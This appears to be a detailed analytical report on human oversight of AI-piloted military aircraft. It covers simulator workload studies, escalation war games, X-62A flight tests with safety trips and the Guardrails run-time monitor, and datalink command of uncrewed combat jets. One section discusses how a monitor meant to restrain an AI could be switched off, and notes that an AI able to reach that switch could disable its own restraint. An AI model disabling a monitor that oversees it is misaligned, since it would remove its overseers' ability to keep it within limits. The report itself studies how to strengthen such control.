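When pilots in the simulator lost track of a drone, they often looked first at a different one, usually the one they had dealt with most recently. This delayed them by a fraction of a second, but the same mistake with an abort command would stop the wrong drone. The display should therefore put the abort button next to the drone that is attacking, or let one command stop every attack at once.

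These times are also far shorter than a real takeover would take. The clock started when the pilot's eyes left the message, and the times exclude reading it, working out what the drone is doing, choosing a response and sending it. The pilots were not flying their helicopter either.

In other studies, the limit was higher or lower depending on the operator's task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 unmanned aircraft efficiently. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators monitored the health of their drones, analysed sensor data and reassigned aircraft. They managed fairly well with three drones but found more than six difficult.

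Part of the reason is that aircraft can get in each other's way. The paper describes mission complexity as growing exponentially, though the number of pairs that might conflict grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of aircraft. Three aircraft make three pairs, six make 15 and eight make 28. Grouping the drones into teams helped, because operators could direct a team and leave its members to avoid one another. But if a pilot approves an attack by a team, software may decide which aircraft fires and at which target, and each decision left to software makes the pilot's approval less specific.

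Proposed ratios range from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. On this evidence, three looks manageable, provided the software is reliable and the pilot's own aircraft needs little attention. Eight is within Porat and colleagues' figure for supervision, but it is above the number at which the ground operators struggled, and those operators were not flying a fighter or evading missiles.

With eight wingmen, a pilot could have too little time to veto their proposals. Suppose the pilot looks at each wingman for five seconds in turn and at nothing else. Each of three wingmen would go unwatched for 10 seconds at a time, but each of eight would go unwatched for 35 seconds, in which a jet at 200 metres per second covers 7 km. If the pilot has 10 seconds to veto a wingman's proposal, the time will often run out before the pilot has looked at that wingman. An alarm would help with one proposal,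 but an enemy attack could set off eight alarms together.

These results fit Lieutenant General Cropsey's warning in December 2026 that the Air Force risks drowning people in data. Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants to make the battle simple for the user, with an interface that, like a phone, is complex inside and easy to use. But simplifying the battle means that the software leaves some information out. If it leaves out the sign that a target is an airliner, the pilot will quickly and intuitively make the wrong decision.

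### War games about escalation

An aircraft that carries out its pilot's every command can still start a war if the other side misreads its actions. Governments have little experience of crises between autonomous forces, so researchers study them through war games, in which people play commanders or officials in an invented crisis.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports one of these games. The speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. The game suggested that crewed systems may be better than uncrewed ones at deterring an enemy, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. The researchers call their work exploratory.

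Using autonomy as a signal is risky because the other side may not be able to detect it. In *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, retired submarine commander Thomas Shugart lists what rival countries could and couldn't check about each other's uncrewed systems. They could see where an aircraft was and perhaps how it was armed, but could not easily tell whether a human or software was controlling it. A commander who gives software more freedom in order to look determined may therefore take on the extra risk without sending any message.

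Shugart tested possible rules for uncrewed systems in a tabletop exercise with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. The scenario, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was set six years ahead in the South China Sea. The United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines, and US and Chinese forces both deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the players included scholars of AI risk and people from AI companies, governments and armed forces. Founders Pledge is a charity, and it runs the fund that helped pay for the project.

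The participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused to. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, because American engineers would probably program the systems that way anyway. But in *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), he also writes that scenario exercises indicate such rules may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

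One of his proposals is that a country should be able to signal when it has lost control of an uncrewed aircraft. If a CCA lost its link and drifted over a border, the other side could then treat the incursion as a fault instead of an attack. An enemy would also learn from the signal that its jamming had worked, and a country could send it falsely to excuse a deliberate intrusion. Even so, the signal seems worth having in peacetime, when most link losses will be accidents and a misunderstanding could do much more harm than the loss of an aircraft.

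In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, asked groups of national security professionals to plan a response to a crisis in which an enemy shoots down an American aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. According to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

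Real events show a similar pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But a leader who expects a mild response may be more willing to send drones into danger, and an opponent may be more willing to shoot at them. Lin-Greenberg expects confrontations to be more frequent but usually less intense.

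Both results can be right, because his games concerned the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft and RAND's finding was about fast autonomous systems. Together they are a good argument against letting a CCA shoot back to save itself during a crisis. A government can probably choose not to retaliate for the loss of a CCA, but if the CCA kills an enemy pilot first, the other government has a death to respond to. The argument is weaker when a CCA is defending the crewed fighter beside it, because holding fire may also lead to a death.

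War games have well-known weaknesses as evidence. Most organisers never repeat a game with the same scenario and new players, so nobody can tell whether a result comes from the technology or from the players. The rules can also determine the result. If they let autonomous vehicles react first, for example, the vehicles will seem fast to the players because of that rule. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared remotely operated ground vehicles with autonomous ones by changing the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game.

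Lin-Greenberg dealt with some of this by repeating his games with control groups and checking the results in a survey experiment with military officers. He could not test how Chinese or Russian officers would respond, as Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) points out. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used many more players, 107 national security experts, in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. But it compared them with language models playing the same roles, so the game is more relevant to AI advisers than to aircraft.

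### What simulators leave out

When AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA's announcement does not identify the differences, so outsiders can't judge whether they affected safety or only performance.

Sensors are probably a bigger difference between simulation and real flight. In a dogfight simulation, the AI usually receives the enemy's exact position and speed. In the air, a warning receiver can report threats that don't exist, radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and an infrared camera can lose a target against the sky. Search, a test pilot, points out that the AI on the X-62A also received the enemy's data ready-made, in what might be fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors could produce megabits every second. A flight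 test can therefore leave out the problems of real sensors, just as the simulation did. The omission matters for human control because the pilot who approves a shot relies on the same sensors as the software.

Simulators also don't reproduce the strain of real operations. Nobody in a desktop trial is pulling 7 g, nearing the end of a long shift or afraid of dying. Pilots who volunteer for an experiment on automation are also likely to be watching for the automation to fail.

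A strong practical argument for simulation is that some failures are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to cause on purpose in the air. If a handover fails once in a thousand attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. A fault with a one-in-ten chance of appearing on each flight would have had an 11 percent chance of not appearing on any of them. In simulation, engineers can cut the link at every tenth of a second of a missile launch sequence, then repeat the tests with a different wind.

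In the earlier AlphaDogfight trials, Heron's agents went below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive fights. Heron concentrated on the problem before the final, and when Banger took the last fight down to that altitude, Falco stayed above it. Learning the same lesson with real aircraft would have destroyed many of them. Cropsey argues more generally that the Air Force should make its errors with CCAs in virtual space "before I have to put flesh and blood on the line".

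Repeated trials are much more useful for testing software than for testing people. Heron could run billions of dogfights, but the experiments with human supervisors had five, nine, 17 and 24 participants. After a first link failure, pilots also expect another, so they react faster than they would in service. An air force could measure reaction times more realistically by including a single unannounced link failure in weeks of routine simulator training, though it would get only one good measurement from each pilot.

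## Flight tests with a safety pilot aboard

Much of the detailed public evidence about handing control of a real fighter to AI and taking it back comes from the X-62A. Its crew feel the g-forces a simulator leaves out, and they fly near other real aircraft. They can switch off the AI without using a radio, so the Air Force can fly software it would not yet trust in an uncrewed jet.

### An aircraft that imitates other aircraft

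The X-62A began as a two-seat F-16. By 1995 engineers had converted it to imitate other aircraft, so test pilots could try out a design before anyone built it. A test computer reads the front pilot's stick and moves the tail, rudder and wing surfaces to make the F-16 respond like another aircraft. Prince gives a C-17 transport, a 747 and a Cessna as examples in *The AI Test Force*.

An AI agent replaces the front pilot's stick and sends commands to the test computer. The pilot in command sits in the rear seat with a separate set of controls. The F-16's original flight control computer keeps running alongside the test system, according to *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (2022) by Calspan, which helped develop the aircraft.

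This layout makes it much easier to try new software. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a data sheet from before the AI flights, explains that engineers could change the test software quickly, without long verification, because flight safety depended on the safety pilot and an automatic monitor with fourfold redundancy rather than on that software. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told Prince that the crew are "never really at risk" even when the software performs badly.

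The conversion also removed the aircraft's gun and its ability to fire AIM-120 missiles, according to *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Kivioja, Larson and colleagues, 1996). The weapons in the AI dogfights and missile-evasion tests existed only in software.

### Envelope, trips, monitor and pilot

AI agents on the X-62A must stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the F-16 can handle. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft if a test goes wrong. The margin must be large because a pilot might need three seconds to notice a problem and act, and a jet diving at 200 metres per second loses 600 metres in that time.

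When the X-62A approaches a safety limit, an automatic trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot, who then flies it as an ordinary F-16. In 1996 Kivioja and colleagues counted more than 100 of these trips, which guarded against excessive loads, sensor or computer failures, and vibration that could damage the structure. The Air Current reports that the system now monitors more than 200 limits.

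A trip is an uncomfortable, forced handover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, was a safety pilot in DARPA's ACE programme. He told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve, so the pilot almost has to take a breath and wait. A pilot who grabs the stick immediately may disturb a recovery that is already working. Gray still calls the trips very good protection, and says every AI flight test has been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

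Trips can also stop an experiment before it produces any data. Kivioja and colleagues planned 18 versions of the aircraft's handling for a series of landing tests in 1995, but dropped six because they either tripped off in flight or did not match the handling the team had asked for. When an AI repeatedly trips the system, testers learn that it reaches the limits, but not whether it would have recovered by itself.

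A run-time monitor acts before the safety trips activate, gradually adjusting the commands as a limit approaches so that the experiment can continue. The Guardrails flights of September 2024 used one on the X-62A, and Singletary and colleagues believe these were the first flights of a full-size aeroplane with a controller based on barrier functions. For the earlier AI flights, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the software that linked the agents to the aircraft, as well as the simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols.

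The safety pilot is the last protection, and the only one that can respond to a situation nobody programmed for. The published examples of safety trips concern the X-62A's own loads, computers and structure. None of these trips would detect another jet on a collision course, which a pilot could see by looking outside.

### The first AI flights, December 2022

AI agents from two programmes flew the X-62A in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought a simulated adversary beyond visual range, while the ACE agents fought simulated opponents at close range. SpaceWar names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL as developers of ACE agents. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) puts the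 total time under AI control at more than 17 hours.

The opponents were simulated, so the safety pilot had to watch only the X-62A and the edges of its airspace. This was a sensible way to begin, but it left out the most dangerous part of a dogfight, the risk of colliding with the other aircraft.

Engineers could replace one AI with another in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other. An official from the laboratory's programme said the team could change an agent in response to flight data and fly it again the same day because the safety trips would catch a bad change.

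### Dogfights with a crewed F-16, 2023

In 2023 the ACE team replaced the simulated opponent with a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). This order makes sense because the human pilot can see the AI's aircraft and control the distance when following it, but has a much worse view when the AI attacks from behind. In a nose-to-nose pass, neither aircraft has much time to correct a mistake.

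The two jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is their combined speed, as seems likely, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until then to see whether the AI would turn away could hardly have acted in time. Safety in such a pass depends mostly on planning it so that the aircraft miss each other, and on the pilot taking over early if the geometry looks wrong.

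Even so, 2,000 feet is four times the minimum distance in pilots' training rules. Valpiani told Prince that the school's work with DARPA focused mainly on making sure the algorithms obeyed the norms it expects of human pilots. The 2023 flights therefore tested a more restrained AI than the AlphaDogfight winner, which had never learned those rules.

Kohler reports that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This shows how quickly engineers can work when trips and a safety pilot protect the aircraft. But the flights are weaker evidence of safety than 21 flights of one fixed controller would be, since a change that removes one fault may introduce another. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because, as Valpiani pointed out, it can produce two completely different results when given the same task twice.

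The safety pilots could disengage the AI without relying on the AI itself. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. He does not say whether this was also true of the programme's other flights, how many dogfights there were, or whether an automatic trip ever disengaged the AI.

The safety pilot never used the takeover switch, which is fairly good evidence that the AI did nothing to alarm an experienced pilot who was watching for trouble. But nobody had to attempt an emergency takeover, so the flights don't show whether one would work in the middle of a dogfight.

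Officials were confident enough to have Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall fly in the AI-piloted aircraft on 2 May 2024. APL and its partners had been testing for that one flight since April.

### Guardrails, September 2024

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot gave all the commands and was told to try to break the limits. Some tests included a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross.

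| Limits in force | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Guardrails capped the command, and the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| Height between 18,700 and 22,700 ft | Started just under 21,000 ft, pushed up at the ceiling, then down at the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near the limits |
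| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the geofence and stayed there |
| Geofence and height floor | Flew at the geofence with the nose about five degrees down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up; about 40 seconds after Guardrails began to intervene, the pilot took over |
| Geofence, height floor and load | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the floor, with slight load overshoots |

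Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, and the results support this for the geofence and the height limits. The load overshoots were small and came from a simplification in the model. Guardrails capped the load it commanded but not the load the aircraft reached. In the model, the aircraft approaches the commanded load smoothly and never exceeds it, while the real F-16 responds in a more complicated way. The simplest solution would probably be to set the cap slightly below 4 g.

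The omission of speed was more serious. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and its model did not include changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues mention "rapid speed losses" in some of the tests and suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A monitor can therefore keep an aircraft within every limit it enforces while the aircraft becomes slow and hard to manoeuvre. A pilot aboard can feel this happening and push the throttle forward, but the designers of an uncrewed jet would have to plan for it in advance.

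Limits can also conflict. In one test Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees beside the geofence while the pilot was descending towards the height floor. A level turn at that bank needs about 3.9 g, so under a 4 g cap the aircraft could hold its height but could hardly climb without rolling out of the turn, which would take it closer to the geofence. Guardrails handled this, partly because it had begun to turn early. Singletary and colleagues found that it also intervened sooner than necessary near the floor.

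The tests did not show the monitor restraining an AI. The results are still relevant because the proof covers human and AI commands alike, and a test pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a hard test of the monitor. But a human moves the stick smoothly and perhaps a few times a second, while an AI can reverse its command every time the computer updates. Rapid reversals could make the overshoots and the bouncing worse. Molnar and colleagues put a similar monitor over a neural network flying an X-62A model. After they tuned it, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits, but only in simulation.

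The Air Force may have taken this step in flight in April 2026. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS put a third-party AI agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits that their users set. He gives no results, so it is unclear whether the rules ever had to constrain the agent.

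### A monitor that the pilot can switch off

The Guardrails monitor had almost all the control during the 25 seconds it held the X-62A parallel to the geofence. The pilot kept commanding hard rolls towards the forbidden airspace, with little effect on the flight path. In the test with a geofence and a floor, however, a pilot ended the monitor's control by taking over.

The monitor can reasonably override the pilot's stick movements but yield when the pilot takes over, because the two actions are different kinds of evidence about what the pilot wants. A pilot may steer towards a boundary because of a mistake, disorientation or a blackout, and the monitor should override the stick in all of these cases. Taking over requires a separate, deliberate act, and a pilot who does it has probably noticed something missing from the monitor's model, such as another aircraft or falling airspeed.

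Letting a human switch off the monitor weakens the guarantee that the aircraft will stay within its limits. Test pilots have little reason to misuse the switch, but a combat pilot about to lose a target at the edge of a boundary has a strong one. Air forces could discourage casual use by recording every disengagement and reviewing it after landing.

An AI in the front pilot's place should have no access to that switch. Otherwise the AI could disable the monitor that is supposed to restrain it.

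Singletary and colleagues also had to choose how much control to leave the pilot near a limit. The bouncing at the height limits came from control shifting rapidly between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. They could have reduced it by letting the backup take over more completely, but they gave high priority to keeping the pilot's authority. Preserving the primary controller's authority matters much less when an AI is flying, so a designer could give the backup more control and accept that the AI would fight less well near the limits.

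### Missile evasion, autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, AI agents flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles in a Lockheed Martin project called Have Remy, which the company revealed in February 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes the project as the first time the company's own AI had direct control of the aircraft.

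Aerospace America gives the best account of the handovers. Two crew members took off by hand, chose an AI agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft to evade a simulated missile. Once it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit, the crew took back control and either landed or set up the next run.

There were about half a dozen flights. If each test point began with a new press of the button, they included more than 100 handovers in each direction, far more than most simulator experiments with pilots. But neither Lockheed Martin nor Aerospace America reports how often a run ended because the agent exceeded a limit, or how long the crew took to regain control. Even 100 handovers without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent.

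The project measured whether skills learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft. It did not measure how many missiles the agents avoided, and some scenarios made escape impossible. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved up to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the flight tests. Before flying, the students from the Test Pilot School sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air.

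That rehearsal prepares a safety pilot to compare what the aircraft is doing with what it did on the ground. Lockheed Martin was also testing algorithms that make the same comparison automatically. The agents still surprised the crew. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled one that needed to turn left. It banked right and pushed, where a human pilot would bank left and pull. This lifted the crew out of their seats, and the agent then put the aircraft into a dive.

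An unusual manoeuvre like this is difficult to supervise because, for a second or two, a clever way to evade a missile can look the same as the first sign of a fault. A pilot who takes over whenever the AI does something unfamiliar will interrupt its best manoeuvres as well as its errors, but waiting for a clear sign of danger means relying on the trips. Being thrown around also makes the job harder, and Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

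Lockheed Martin presents Have Remy as proof that crews can monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The flights are reasonable evidence for control, since the crew repeatedly regained control of the aircraft. The evidence that crews can understand the agents is weaker, because Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things that fighter pilots would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile.

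OJ Sanchez, head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, told reporters that when the missile warning came, the pilot "didn't have to do anything", according to Defense One (2026). The AI flew the manoeuvre, but by Aerospace America's account the crew had given it control before the missile appeared. In service, the aircraft might have to take control from a pilot who was doing something else, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Have Remy is good evidence that software can fly the evasion, but provides little evidence on whether it should be able to start one without the pilot's permission.

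### Intercepts with a real sensor, April 2026

In the 2022 flights the AI fought simulated adversaries. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested the AI with a real sensor and a real target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked the T-38 and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position.

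This replaces the ready-made target data that weakened the earlier tests. Lockheed Martin reports 27 successes but not the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It also does not mention decoys, cloud or a second aircraft crossing in front of the target, any of which could make an infrared sensor follow the wrong object.

In the 2026 HAVE HEAT flights, the AI also took over the job of locking on to the target, a step that the Air Force's promise about weapon release does not clearly cover. The test wing's spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human operators had done this in earlier simulated dogfights, which he dated to 2024, while the AI flew the aircraft (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

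An infrared sensor gives off no signal, so the T-38 would have had no radar warning. Targets in later tests may get one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force expects to finish installing a new radar on the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. If the AI is allowed to lock on with that radar, the tests would be a good opportunity to find out whether a safety pilot can anticipate a lock-on and stop it before the target's crew are warned.

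The X-62A flights have barely tested stopping an attack. Switching off the AI in a dogfight returns the aircraft to a human, and with no weapon aboard, there is nothing else to make safe. Nobody in the published tests had to cancel an approved shot, disarm a missile or decide in seconds whether a target was still lawful.

### Moving the safety pilot to the ground

The X-62A's safety pilot has a wired switch and a direct view, and can feel the aircraft move. A remote pilot of a CCA would have none of these advantages. A satellite link can add 2.4 seconds of delay. At the 1,200-mile-per-hour closing speed of the 2023 passes, two jets would get about 4,200 feet closer in that time, more than twice the distance at which they passed. If the remote pilot also took a second to react, the jets would get nearly 6,000 feet closer. A direct radio link from a nearby fighter would remove most of the delay,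 but the fighter's pilot would be busy flying their own aircraft.

A safety trip would also be harder for a remote pilot to handle. Gray's description suggests that a trip looks alarming even to a pilot in the aircraft, who feels the recovery begin. A remote pilot would see the aircraft apparently going out of control for more than a second after it had started to recover, and might send commands that made things worse. It would help if the aircraft levelled off before the handover, as the XQ-58A did, especially if it ignored the remote pilot's commands until the recovery was complete.

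A remote pilot cannot intervene once the datalink fails, but the takeovers in Have Remy and Guardrails involved no command link that could fail, no timer and no fallback.

The X-62A could help to fill this gap. Its current upgrade will add modern network data communications, Kohler reports. A pilot on the ground could then supervise the AI and send abort commands over that link, while engineers delayed the messages, dropped some of them or cut the link partway through a simulated attack. The safety pilot would remain in the rear seat and would have the difficult task of waiting long enough before taking control to see whether the fallback worked.

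## Flight tests and missile firings with nobody aboard

Since October 2025, fighter pilots and ground operators have commanded uncrewed combat jets by radio in a series of American tests. The United States, Turkey and Australia have also fired air-to-air missiles from such jets. The humans in all of these flights depended on a datalink, unlike the X-62A's safety pilots, who were aboard the aircraft. Most public information about the flights comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers, who describe orders that the aircraft carried out and seldom mention orders that arrived late or had to be cancelled.

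### Two layers of software

An order to a CCA passes through two programs. Mission autonomy software plans how to carry it out, and flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, does the basic flying. If an operator orders a patrol, the mission software determines where to turn and the flight software banks the aircraft. The flight software can also take off, follow a planned route and land, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

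Different companies can supply the two layers. In February 2026 the Air Force paired the YFQ-42A with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software and the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind. Every supplier must follow a common government standard, so the Air Force can in principle load any company's program onto either aircraft. Colonel Helfrich wants this so that the Air Force does not depend on a single supplier.

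This is a sensible way to buy software, but it could make the aircraft harder to predict. Given the same order to patrol an area, one program may turn towards an unknown aircraft while another holds its course. A pilot used to Sidekick could be surprised by Hivemind. It would help if the Air Force defined in the common standard exactly what an aircraft does when it receives an abort, so that at least this stays the same when the software changes.

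### An F-22 pilot and an MQ-20

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, paid for the demonstration, and Lockheed Martin and the radio maker L3Harris took part, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. General Atomics was competing for a CCA production contract at the time (Defense One, 2025). The company wanted to show "the art of the possible", so it had little reason to publicise any problems.

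The F-22 pilot gave orders to the MQ-20 on a tablet. The orders passed through a module on the F-22 called GRACE to an L3Harris radio, which sent them to a matching radio on the MQ-20, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone With Tablet*. The link between the two aircraft appears to have been direct, without a satellite.

Lockheed Martin (2025) describes the F-22 pilot's orders as "control directions", which suggests the pilot had at least some flight control authority. Software turned those orders into flight. General Atomics called the mission "hypothetical", so nobody had to authorise a real weapon release.

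Lockheed Martin's OJ Sanchez said the flight showed that the pilot of a single-seat fighter could command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". One pilot did so once, which doesn't establish whether the interface is simple enough to use in a fight. In a 5 g turn, a forearm and hand that weigh 2 kg feel like 10 kg, and the pilot has to lift them to touch the right part of a tablet's screen. A tablet is probably fine for setting up a patrol, but a physical switch on the stick or throttle would be better for an abort, because the pilot's hands are already there.

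An F-22 and an MQ-20 rehearsed a patrol and simulated engagements in a second flight together, reported in February 2026. According to Army Recognition, the flight used the government's own reference version of the mission software and a tactical datalink. Air Force Times says the idea is to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. That is a fair description of the plan, but command authority matters most when the aircraft does something the pilot does not want, and the published accounts do not describe this happening.

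An F-35 has also commanded an MQ-20 over a beyond-line-of-sight link at Edwards Air Force Base. The equipment included a tablet called Bashi, according to *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026). Beyond line of sight, the pilot cannot see whether the drone obeyed and depends entirely on the return link.

### Four hours under one ground operator

The YFQ-42A made its first semi-autonomous flight in February 2026. Sidekick controlled the aircraft for more than four hours while a human operator on the ground gave it "various commands". General Atomics reported that the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy".

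The ground operator decided what the aircraft should do and Sidekick controlled how the aircraft did it, so the operator had the kind of flight control authority that matters for a CCA. General Atomics did not say what or how many commands the operator gave, or how it measured accuracy. Four hours is long enough to expose software that crashes or gradually loses track of its position, but it is much weaker evidence about rare errors. Even if the operator had given one command a minute and the aircraft had carried out all 240 correctly, a true failure rate of about 1 percent would still be quite possible.

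Besides an accurate response to commands, an operator needs to be able to replace an order that the aircraft is already carrying out, and to know that the replacement has arrived. Four hours of flying gave General Atomics plenty of chances to test this, for example by ordering a turn and cancelling it halfway through. The company may have done so, but the published description covers only orders that the aircraft completed.

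At about the same time, Shield AI made a broader claim for Hivemind, saying that the software lets aircraft avoid no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". The company was describing the software's general abilities. Hivemind had flown on several other aircraft, including the MQ-20, but not yet on the YFQ-44A. These abilities are useful if a CCA loses its link and has to fly itself home around a closed area. They would also let it continue an attack, so somebody has to decide which missions the software may complete alone.

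### An F-22 pilot and a YFQ-44A

In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA but did not control them. Anduril was still working towards such control using simulations and equipment on the aircraft, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A. The drone's software carried them out by performing what the Air Force called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

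Units from two Air Force bases took part in the test, along with the F-22 programme office and a software engineering group, according to 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group that is preparing CCAs for service, was also involved. The pilot probably used a tablet, since TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that the Air Force plans to fit its F-22s with them for this purpose.

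Stassis says the F-22 completed "airborne tactical command and in-flight control" of the drone. This could mean that a ground operator handed the whole aircraft to the F-22 pilot after take-off and took it back for landing, as Predator crews do. It could also mean that the ground operator remained responsible for the aircraft throughout and let the F-22 pilot give it tactical orders.

Whether control is shared or fully handed over matters if the link between the two jets fails. Under the shared arrangement, a ground operator who still has a link could take over immediately. If the F-22 pilot has sole control, the drone needs a rule for who may command it next, or it has to start its fallback. But sharing control risks conflicting orders, or neither person watching the drone. The Pentagon's safety precept that one operator should keep positive control throughout fits the full handover better.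 For a first test, though, keeping a ground operator ready to step in would have been the cautious choice.

October's test involved one pilot and one drone, whereas past proposals had three to eight drones per fighter. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. This is a significant step for the software, but it raises the question of how a formation should respond when only some of its aircraft receive an order. If a pilot cancels an attack by four aircraft and only three receive the message, the fourth may continue alone, or it may follow the others when it sees them turn away. A designer has to choose between these, and following the others seems safer.

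As far as the published accounts show, nobody cancelled an order at a critical moment during these flights or deliberately cut a datalink to see what the aircraft would do. This doesn't mean the aircraft can't cope, because test teams often do such things before a demonstration without announcing them. But outsiders have no results from which to judge how well the aircraft cope.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

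A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one. General Atomics attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft" in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. On 21 May, General Atomics announced that flights had resumed.

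Weight and centre of gravity are among the most basic inputs to an autopilot. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than its autopilot has calculated needs about 5 percent more speed to fly at the same angle to the airflow. The centre of gravity determines how strongly the aircraft responds when the tail pushes the nose up or down. If it is farther back than the autopilot has calculated, a normal command may raise the nose too far and stall the wing. If it is farther forward, the nose may not rise enough. Just after take-off, the aircraft has very little height in which to recover from either error. General Atomics has not said which way the error went.

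The autopilot is separate from the mission software that Collins and Shield AI write, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Since the autopilot handles take-offs, Sidekick probably had nothing to do with the crash. Neither a better AI pilot nor a clearer display of what the AI intended would have prevented it.

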